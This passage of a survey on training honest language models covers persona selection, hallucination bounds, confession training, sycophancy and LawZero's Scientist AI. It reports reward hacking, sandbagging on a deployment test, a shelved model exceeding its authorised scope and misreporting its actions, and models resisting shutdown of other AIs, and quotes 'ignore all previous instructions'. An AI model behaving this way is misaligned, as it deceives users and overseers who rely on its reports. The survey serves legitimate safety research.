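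The transfer to other misconceptions was weaker than the headline figures suggest. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the score on those misconceptions by only five points, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it by more than 23. Joshi and colleagues also noted that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often correct, a pattern that a model could exploit. The benchmark also measures truthfulness rather than honesty. Finally, Alpaca had already been through instruction tuning, so strictly speaking the experiment tested re-selecting a speaker in a finished assistant.

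Training on the false answers worked just as easily as training on the truthful ones. If a few hundred examples can select a truthful speaker, a similar number can presumably select a liar. The small number of examples needed is therefore also evidence that honesty selected this way could easily be reversed by later training.

### Arithmetic with and without truthful speakers

Joshi and colleagues could not rearrange Alpaca's pretraining corpus to see where its truthful persona came from, so they built a miniature corpus of equations and trained small models on it from scratch. Each equation began with a speaker's name. They gave each operator two possible meanings and picked one at random as the true one. If a symbol's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful speaker would usually combine 3 and 2 to get 5, while an untruthful speaker would usually get 1.

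The corpus had two versions. In one, truthful speakers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and untruthful speakers used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each of the main speakers was truthful about only two of the four operators, with little overlap between speakers, so no group was generally truthful. Both versions also included four extra speakers, D to G, who ranged from untruthful to truthful but never used the fourth operator. The experiment tested what the model would predict when one of these four speakers used that operator.

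When trained on the corpus with a truthful group, the model predicted true answers for G, the most truthful of the four, and false answers for D, the least truthful. When trained on the other corpus, it showed no clear pattern. It even tended to predict false answers for G, because the main speaker who most resembled G happened to be wrong about the fourth operator. Both corpora contained true answers for every operator, but only the first had anything connecting the speakers who gave them.

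The researchers also tested whether simple classifiers could recover the answers from the internal activity of the model trained with a truthful group, just before it answered. Depending on the speaker, one classifier recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and another recovered the false answer in 79% to 96%. Control classifiers for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded in less than 50%. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one to suit the speaker. Joshi and colleagues suggested that this could explain why fine-tuning makes models truthful so readily, since it only has to change which answer the model selects.

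The arithmetic result supports changing pretraining at least as much as it supports post-training. Post-training can select a truthful speaker only if truthful speakers are recognisable as a group in the corpus, and developers can influence that by labelling them. Joshi and colleagues suggested that fact-checking websites may already provide a few such labels, which a model could use to sort the remaining speakers. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to real text, because in the miniature corpus every speaker was named, true and false answers were equally easy to compute, and truthful speakers agreed about nearly everything.

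### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) later extended the idea from truthfulness to the assistant's whole character. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond that way, and they expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character in other respects too.

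Proponents use the idea that later training selects among characters already in the base model to explain some strange results. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely than most to be malicious, so on this view the training had selected a malicious character. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code outright, the same code no longer had this broad effect, which fits the explanation because a programmer who supplies what a customer ordered needn't be malicious.

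Suppose an operator wants an assistant to keep its system prompt secret. A developer could train it to tell users that it doesn't know what its instructions are, or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the lie would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, so they recommend the second reply. If they are right, post-training can make a model less honest even when developers don't think of that training as being about honesty.

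Some of the supporting evidence comes from studies of models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues cite work that found an "Assistant axis", a direction in this activity that tracks how closely a model is playing its usual role. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Other work found that the activity behind a fine-tuned model's malicious answers also occurs when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find patterns carried over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, so the published evidence may overstate how much post-training reuses existing patterns.

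They would still add stories of AIs behaving well, in pretraining or midtraining, because one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the AIs in its corpus are like HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They cite the results of *Alignment Pretraining* in support. The claim that a base model "already contains honest speakers" surely holds for people, but honest machines are much rarer in its training text, and post-training may draw on both kinds of speaker.

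Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network is like a simulator and the Assistant is the only thing in it with goals. At the other, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them, so an honest Assistant could be part of a deception. An honest persona, whether prepared in pretraining or selected later, would be enough to make the model honest in the first case but not in the second.

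### Why clean text is not enough

Advocates of post-training also argue against relying on clean data, because a model can state falsehoods that appear nowhere in its corpus. Asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told to answer only if it knew, a leading open model of 2025 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that base models should be expected to make such mistakes even if every document in the corpus is correct.

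They compared writing correct text with the apparently easier task of recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose that the corpus contains only valid ones. Now set a test. Half of the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the corpus, and half are errors drawn at random. The base model serves as the judge by accepting any text to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it judges wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the share of errors among the texts it writes itself, then

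$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the set of accepted texts, A, and the share of the corpus that falls in A.

For each person in a corpus of correct birthdays, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is about 0.003. If the model misjudges 10% of the items in the test and δ is 0.01, at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 18.7%, of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

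The inequality takes only a few steps to derive. The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and because each half of the test counts for one half, doubling the error rate gives

$$2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{valid texts outside } A) + \frac{|\mathcal{E} \cap A|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

The errors that the model accepts each have a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability under the model is at least the second term. The first term covers the valid texts that the model rejects, which lie outside A. The model assigns at most δ less probability to texts outside A than the corpus does. Each of these texts has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so the valid ones together have at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability outside A must go to errors. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

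A model could avoid the bound by being badly calibrated, but pretraining discourages that. If the texts in A had too much or too little total probability, the model could lower its next-token loss by scaling their probabilities down or up. A well-trained base model will therefore have a small δ, and a base model that never makes errors must be miscalibrated.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also derived a floor from the corpus alone. They count singletons, questions that the training data answers exactly once, and divide by the number of training examples N to get the singleton rate sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

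$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{6 \ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{m}$$

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of a billion training examples are singletons and each question has 364 wrong answers, the floor is about 19%, less δ. Facts that come up once are a good guide to how many never come up at all, and about those the model can only guess.

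Even a perfect filter therefore can't stop a base model from making up birthdays, and selecting a truthful persona can't supply the missing dates. But a model can say that it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise admitted ignorance would never hallucinate. Post-training looks like the natural place to teach a model to admit ignorance, because when it should do so depends on what it has learned.

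Still, the theorem leaves some room for changes to pretraining to help. Real corpora also contain false statements, which push the error rate above the floor. The singleton count excludes "I don't know" replies, so a corpus where people more often admitted ignorance of obscure matters would generally have a lower floor. A made-up birthday also isn't a lie by Ren and colleagues' definition, since a model that gives three different dates has no belief to contradict.

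### Training on what the model already believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), by researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford, found that fine-tuning a model on its own writing, with doubtful claims removed, improved accuracy more than fine-tuning it on verified facts. The researchers fine-tuned three assistant models of about seven billion parameters each to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some copies learned from Wikipedia text and others from the model's own writing. The researchers split that writing into single claims, discarded the doubtful ones and joined the rest into new training texts.

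They decided which claims were doubtful either by checking each one against Wikipedia or by using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They treated the probe's prediction as the model's own belief. They made the training texts the same length and included a control that kept claims at random. The table gives the percentage of correct claims in new biographies.

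| Fine-tuning data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own claims, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own claims, believed by the model | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The training data in the last row was less accurate than the data in the row above it but produced more accurate models. The researchers suspect that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make claims about things it doesn't know, and that this does more harm than including some false claims. Consistent with this explanation, the gains were generally largest for people and topics that rarely appear on the web. The gains also carried over between subjects. A Mistral model fine-tuned on the claims it made and believed about plots got 68.6% of its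 biographical claims right.

Much of this accuracy came from saying less. The average Mistral biography shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the share of refusals rose from 1% to 29%. The method still relied on some outside facts, because the probe needed some claims checked against Wikipedia before it could work.

Later work supports the warning about unfamiliar facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists several controlled studies in which fine-tuning on facts that the base model didn't know increased hallucination. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains the increase as forgetting, in which new facts interfere with facts the model already had. Training a model to check itself can help. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) taught models to draft an answer, ask themselves a related question, compare the two and then answer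 or abstain. Hallucinations fell by between 9.7% and 53.3%, while recall fell by between 0.4% and 5.7%.

These results suggest that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training teaches the model to claim only what it knows. Rewarding a model for saying what it already believes is also close to rewarding honesty itself, closer than anything in the experiments with toxicity labels. But the scores came from comparing claims with Wikipedia, so they show that the models became more truthful and are only indirect evidence that they became more honest.

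### Rewarding honesty directly

OpenAI has tried to reward honesty itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, admitting uncertainty and openness to correction under pressure. In one kind of scenario, the model has to acknowledge doubt where it could overstate a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small number of these conversations into an otherwise standard run of reinforcement learning. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute, but without these conversations.

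The trained model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system), harmful advice, health and other topics. One of the 44 was the honesty test of Ren and colleagues, so this experiment, unlike most in the field, measured whether a model's statements match its beliefs. When the researchers used only health conversations for the trait training, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. Marks and colleagues would expect this if the training had selected a better character. However, the count of 44 does not show how large the gains were, and nine benchmarks did not improve.

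Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the change would last. Prompts to play a harmful character affected the trait-trained model less than the comparison model, while prompts asking for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. They then fine-tuned a trait-trained model on bad medical advice. It kept the quality of its answers to health questions somewhat better than another model did, and kept its good behaviour elsewhere far better. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection. They also didn't test a model with altered pretraining data, so the result can't show whether honesty from pretraining or from post-training lasts longer. It is still evidence against the idea that whatever post-training teaches is bound to be shallow.

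OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more limited approach. After answering a user, the model is asked to list what the answer should have achieved, judge whether it succeeded, and mention any doubts. A separate scorer rewards this confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating raises the reward for the confession without changing the reward for the original answer.

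The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI counts this as a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess must have been higher. Most of these failures to confess seemed to come from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead.

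A model could learn to exploit the mistakes of the scorer that grades its confessions, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the scorer with a fake solution, so it gets more reward by cheating. When the model is then asked to confess, a denial might also succeed 50% of the time. But the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and if the scorer accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

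One experiment used a deliberately weak scorer. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. Its answers became less accurate as training went on, while its confessions about failed answers approached 100% accuracy, even though the same weak scorer judged both.

Barak and colleagues found that after a later round of training, the model confessed more fully on most tests but did worse on one. In that test, a score above 50% would supposedly prevent the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. The model usually admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't say why, and the motive is the hardest part for an outside observer to discover. Confessions also come too late for a user who has already read the original answer. They help developers find dishonesty, but the assistant may still be dishonest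 in its answers.

### When post-training rewards something else

Post-training selects whatever speaker earns the most reward, which may not be an honest one. The best-known example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI attributes it to giving too much weight to signals of what people prefer, and the usual mathematics of preference training shows how this can happen.

Once people have compared two replies, a and b, developers often fit a reward r so that the difference r(a) − r(b) equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer a. They then train the model to earn more reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. If π₀ gives the probabilities of the replies before this training and π the probabilities after it, the ideal result is

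$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

where a smaller β means a stronger push towards reward. Imagine a user who asks how wide the Great Wall of China looks from the Moon. Reply a plays along and reply b corrects the mistake, and 60% of raters prefer a. The odds are 1.5 to 1. If the model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, it will now play along 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model will play along 98% of the time. Pretraining on the same split would only have taught it to reproduce the split. Reward can turn a mild human preference into a near-certain falsehood, even when the model knows the correct answer.

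Guessing has a similar origin. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to do well on them trains it to guess. They propose penalties like the one in Anthropic's factual test of Mythos 5.1, except that each question would state the required confidence t and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. Post-training also made one honest feature of GPT-4's base model worse. OpenAI's 2023 measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

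Defenders of post-training can reply that these are faults in the reward, and that a better reward would correct them. The trait training by Jagadeesh and colleagues improved scores on a sycophancy test. But the reward has to be right in every important respect, and even a leading laboratory can't be sure of achieving that. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says the company had planned to use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

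Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope users had authorised and at reporting the actions it had taken. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) likewise describes a model that could exceed its instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI designed confessions to expose this kind of dishonesty about a model's own work.

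The decision came three months after OpenAI published its work on trait training. The news reports don't say whether GPT-6.1 Astra had received any of that training, or which stage of training led to the deception. A bad reward could have caused it, but so could a persona the model learned in pretraining and that post-training failed to displace.

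## The case for a different kind of training data: record who said what, and predict what is true

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, blames both stages of training for dishonest models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he argues that people write to achieve goals, so a model that imitates their writing reproduces those goals, and that reinforcement learning then adds sycophancy by rewarding whatever its judges approve of. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build an alternative called Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true instead of imitating what people say.

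When Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, he was surprised that Bengio put so much of the blame on pretraining, since companies work hard to make models pursue goals afterwards. Bengio pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Protecting another system earns a model no obvious reward, but people protect their own kind, so Bengio suspects that models learned the behavior from human text. That is a plausible guess, but only a controlled change to the pretraining data could confirm it.

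If Bengio is right, selecting an honest persona isn't enough, because the model still predicts what such a person would say, mistakes and motives included. Cleaning the corpus isn't enough either, because people also use true sentences to persuade and to sell. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on it in the ordinary way would repeat the claim unless post-training corrected it, and every further copy would make the correction harder. They would keep all the copies but change each one to assert only that someone wrote the sentence. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though he was wrong.

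### From documents to records

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The design begins with contextualization, which turns raw text into two kinds of records. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven theorem. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time. For example, "Red is the best colour" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said that red is the best colour" is either true or false. If the rewriting goes well, every record is true, even when the statement it reports is false.

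A neural network called the Predictor then learns from these records. It takes a statement y and some context x, and gives the probability that y is true. An example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $D_n$ is the set of n records and $P_0$ is the prior, a probability assigned before seeing any of them, which favours simple explanations. The training loss reaches zero only when the Predictor's answer matches $P_n$ on every question.

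Most records only show that somebody made a claim, so the training has to make the Predictor estimate whether the claim itself is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for a record. When a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among these statements, and the Predictor must give it a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach the network to use factual wording even on subjects where the corpus contains no certain facts.

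A user of the finished system can ask what people would say or what is true. The system should assign a probability close to 1 to a flat-Earth society calling the Earth flat, and close to 0 to the Earth being flat. The two wordings work somewhat like the control tokens in conditional training, but they mark how a claim entered the corpus rather than its quality.

### A cold remedy and three sources

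Suppose the corpus contains three communication acts about a herbal remedy. In March 2024 its maker's website stated that it shortens colds. In April a newspaper stated the same. In June 2025 a hospital's review stated that it does not. An ordinary model that learned about the remedy only from these texts would tend to state in about two thirds of its answers that the remedy works.

The Predictor has to estimate how likely each record would be if the remedy worked and if it didn't. The figures here are invented.

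| Record | Probability if the remedy works | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The maker claims that it works | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The newspaper, copying the maker, claims that it works | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The hospital's review claims that it doesn't | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If 30% of such remedies work, the odds that this one does are

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \times \frac{0.50}{0.50} \times \frac{0.10}{0.60} \approx 0.075$$

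which is a probability of about 7%. The maker's claim hardly counts, because a maker would say this in either case, and the newspaper adds nothing because it only copied. A network that overlooked the copying, and thought newspapers three times as likely to print such a claim when it is true, would arrive at 18%. Nobody supplies these figures in training. The network has to work out how makers, newspapers and hospitals behave from the rest of the corpus, which is why the records keep their sources and dates.

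The same network should assign a probability of a little over 90% to the maker of some other remedy claiming that it shortens colds. A language model trained to continue text is in effect always making this second kind of prediction, about what someone would claim.

If the data also include a factual record, the measured length of colds in a trial, and those measurements are four times as likely when the remedy doesn't work, the probability falls to about 2%. But it isn't always clear what counts as a factual record. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although it is not a measurement, a computation or a proof. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) classes even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The choice matters a lot, because if the pipeline entered the hospital's conclusion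 as a fact, the Predictor would treat it as true instead of weighing it against the other evidence.

### Honesty as a faithful estimate

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The data, the prior and the type of model determine its answers, regardless of what effects those answers are likely to have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. For example, its 7% estimate would be a bad one if the hospital had invented its review.

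Ren and colleagues compare a model's statement with its belief. Bengio and colleagues instead compare it with the posterior, which depends on the records and the prior, not on the network's internal state. Their standard is stricter about confidence, because a model that sincerely reports a belief it holds far too strongly is honest for Ren and colleagues but isn't calibrated. It is more lenient about non-committal answers, which a network could give even after working something out in its hidden layers. Bengio accepted this in 2025 because people can act cautiously when the system is unsure, provided they can trust it when it is confident.

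The formal version of that promise concerns unjustified certainty. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails if its answer is within ρ/2 of certainty when the posterior is more than ρ from certainty. If ρ is 0.1, it fails by giving a claim a probability above 95% when the posterior based on the records is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. But their proof takes only a few lines because they assume the hard part, that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all the questions users will ask.

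The design would also change how pressure to lie affects the model. Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote hoax claims when instructed to, but the Predictor would treat an instruction as one more record that somebody wrote something. LawZero expects this to make attacks such as "ignore all previous instructions" much less effective. The drawback is that the Predictor can't write anything, because it only outputs probabilities.

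### Why training must ignore the effects of a prediction

LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who has to forecast the result. The player can ensure the forecast is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

A forecaster can have the same power just by publishing. Suppose a bank's customers read that it has a 30% chance of collapse. Most leave their money in, and the chance is indeed 30%. If they instead read 99%, they rush to withdraw, and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but under the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, the average penalty is about 0.61 for the first and 0.06 for the second. A system that developers rewarded only for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore learn to announce the collapse and so cause it.

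Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing an answer, a rule they call consequence invariance. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and developers may not choose between versions according to how forecasts turned out. A company that tried two versions on its customers and kept the more popular one would break the rule, as would most of the post-training methods described above. Even OpenAI's confession training, which aims for honesty, rewards a model for the effect of its words on a scorer. Developers who later observe a forecast's effects can add them to the records as facts about the world for a new training run.

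The Predictor must still be able to forecast effects, including those of its own answers. It is trained on questions of the form "if the released answer were q, how likely would y be?", and the consequences of q don't feed back into the network. In the bank's case, 30% and 99% are both consistent answers. Separate software chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as taking the less harmful one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

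### What the safety bound claims and assumes

The safety argument concerns a Predictor behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a harm the designers have named, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would push that risk past a set limit despite the guardrail. Causing such a harm would normally require the Predictor to underestimate the risk many times, with the errors all favoring the same outcome.

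Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into groups with nearly the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group when the networks are random, as they are before training. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a group. Then

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

The theorem holds because the dangerous share within each group after training is at most C × R, so the average over all groups can't be higher. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The theorem is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either of them directly in practice.

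They argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes so much coordination. In one of their examples, a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause severe harm on a large scale. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. They add that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a network with one hidden goal could make all the errors for the same reason, which is the case people worry about most.

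Even a tiny R wouldn't show that training will avoid dangerous networks. Networks that write fluent French are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training reliably finds them because fluency lowers the loss. It could find a dangerous trait the same way if that trait lowered the loss too. The LessWrong thread *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes an argument that one would, because goal-directed reasoning is so general that the best predictor of the data may itself pursue goals. Another contributor objects that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations, not by confining a scheming agent and asking it for forecasts.

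Bengio and colleagues agree with the objector. Their training doesn't reward consequences, so nothing in it directly favours dangerous networks, and they expect C to stay small. A network with hidden goals would have to reveal them in its explanations or depart from the posterior on many safety questions, which would raise the loss. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that the Explainer wouldn't reveal those. Their argument gives a reason to expect a small C but doesn't measure it. They suggest looking for dangerous Predictors among trained networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

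The argument also requires that nobody chose the data to steer the result, and that the exact posterior, behind the same guardrail, is itself safe. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the work, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

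### From requirements to a working system

Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm. Contextualizing ordinary text is hard because, for example, a novel may quote a letter that quotes a rumour, and a sarcastic reviewer may say the opposite of what they mean. Wiblin suggested to Bengio on 80,000 Hours that existing language models could identify who said what and, with some human oversight, draft a cautious list of verified facts. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. Models whose honesty is in doubt would then help write the training data for the model that is meant to be honest.

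Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be rare, and would handle them by checking the data and having the system abstain more often. Treating doubtful sentences as communication acts by default also helps, because the pipeline should then mislabel facts as claims more often than claims as facts. The first error loses some information, while the second makes the system treat a falsehood as fact. The same default limits what an attacker can do by planting false pages, but not by corrupting the pipeline itself.

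Factual wording might also not come to mean what its designers intend. The examples known with certainty come mostly from mathematics, computing and measurement, but users will want to ask about history, motives and politics. In those fields the network might learn to treat "X is true" as if it meant "most experts would say X", which would fit nearly all the same records. In 2025 a listener asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he named this kind of drift in meaning.

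Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many records at once, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and disagreements between speakers, so a network that has to account for all of them compactly should settle on the intended meaning. They class this as an assumption and propose to test it by putting the same claim in both wordings, rephrasing it, translating it and checking it against its contradictions. These tests would expose a muddled meaning, but a network that took the claim to mean "most experts would say X" could pass them all. A sharper test would use claims that experts once agreed on but later measurements proved wrong. There is also some reason for caution because the arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues generalised truthfulness only when the corpus contained a truthful group.

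LawZero can't convert an existing language model into the Predictor without losing the safety argument. Training has to start from a random network, which, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, has no coherent goals, so someone would have to pay for pretraining again. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the cost should not be very different from that of an ordinary model, since the raw text and network designs can stay the same. A company that used the Predictor to monitor an equally capable model would need roughly twice the computing power, because it would have to train both. But ordinary pretraining has no Explainer proposing hidden causes for each record, so nobody will know the cost until someone builds the system at scale. Wiblin reports that LawZero has raised about $35 million and that a frontier model would cost billions. Critics fear that the Predictor would arrive too late to make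 a difference.

Fine-tuning an existing model on the new kind of records would be cheaper than training one from scratch. Bengio expects an early, "scrappy" version for which the mathematics probably doesn't hold, and Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning experiments could still provide evidence for the approach. If a fine-tuned model distinguished claims from facts as well as one trained on such records from the start, that would suggest that models don't have to learn the distinction first, contrary to what the Fresh Start Hypothesis would predict.

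As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no published experiment on the full design and no detailed outside critique of the July argument. Fornasiere and colleagues say that step-by-step testing of the separate components is under way. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' models. That use would test how well Scientist AI can estimate harm, but the assistant people talk to would still be trained in the usual way.

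## Can honesty be labelled across a whole corpus?

Korbak and colleagues could label toxic sentences automatically because insults can usually be recognised from their wording. Lies usually can't, because the text doesn't record whether its author believed it. Suppose a schoolteacher in the 1960s read somewhere that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, believed it, and wrote it in a geography primer, and a hoaxer posts the same sentence today knowing it is false. Any classifier that sees only that sentence has to give both the same label, although only the hoaxer is lying.

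### The gap between truth and honesty

A checker can compare a sentence with the facts without knowing anything about its writer, which is one reason Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI. But labels for truth and labels for honesty would often differ. For example, the sentence "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" could appear in a corpus in at least these ways:

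| Where the sentence appears | Truth label | Honesty label |
|---|---|---|
| A primer by a teacher who believes it | false | honest |
| A post by a hoaxer who knows better | false | dishonest |
| An astronomer's article that quotes the myth to correct it | false | honest |
| Dialogue in a novel | false | neither, since the novelist isn't asserting it |
| A sarcastic comment | false | honest, since the writer means the opposite |
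| A tour company's advertisement, by a copywriter who never checked | false | unclear |

If a developer puts a bad token before every false sentence, as in conditional training, the astronomer's article gets one too.

Lies may also be a small share of false claims. If 10 of every 100 false claims in a corpus were lies and the rest were sincere mistakes, a perfect truth labeller would mark 90 honest statements as bad for every 10 dishonest ones. It would also mark as good an advertisement that misleads with well-chosen true sentences. A model trained on these labels could become more truthful but would learn very little about honesty.

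Sometimes it isn't clear whose belief counts. Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although the spokesperson has not.

Liars might still write differently from honest people. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis of articles by Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who made up news. His false articles contained less information and sounded less confident than his genuine ones, presumably because a reporter without facts has to stay vague. That would be a trace of dishonesty, but the evidence comes from one reporter, and a classifier that treated low confidence as a sign of deceit would also penalise writers who honestly admit that they aren't sure. The survey also reports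 that fake news detectors lose accuracy on text unlike their training data.

The most reliable honesty labels come from the speakers. Evans and colleagues cite a 2020 dataset by Denis Peskov and colleagues, for which players of the negotiation game Diplomacy marked their own messages as truthful or deceptive. Nobody can ask everyone who wrote the text on the public internet to do the same, so anyone labelling a whole corpus will mostly be labelling truth, or a proxy for it, rather than honesty.

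### Sentences out of context

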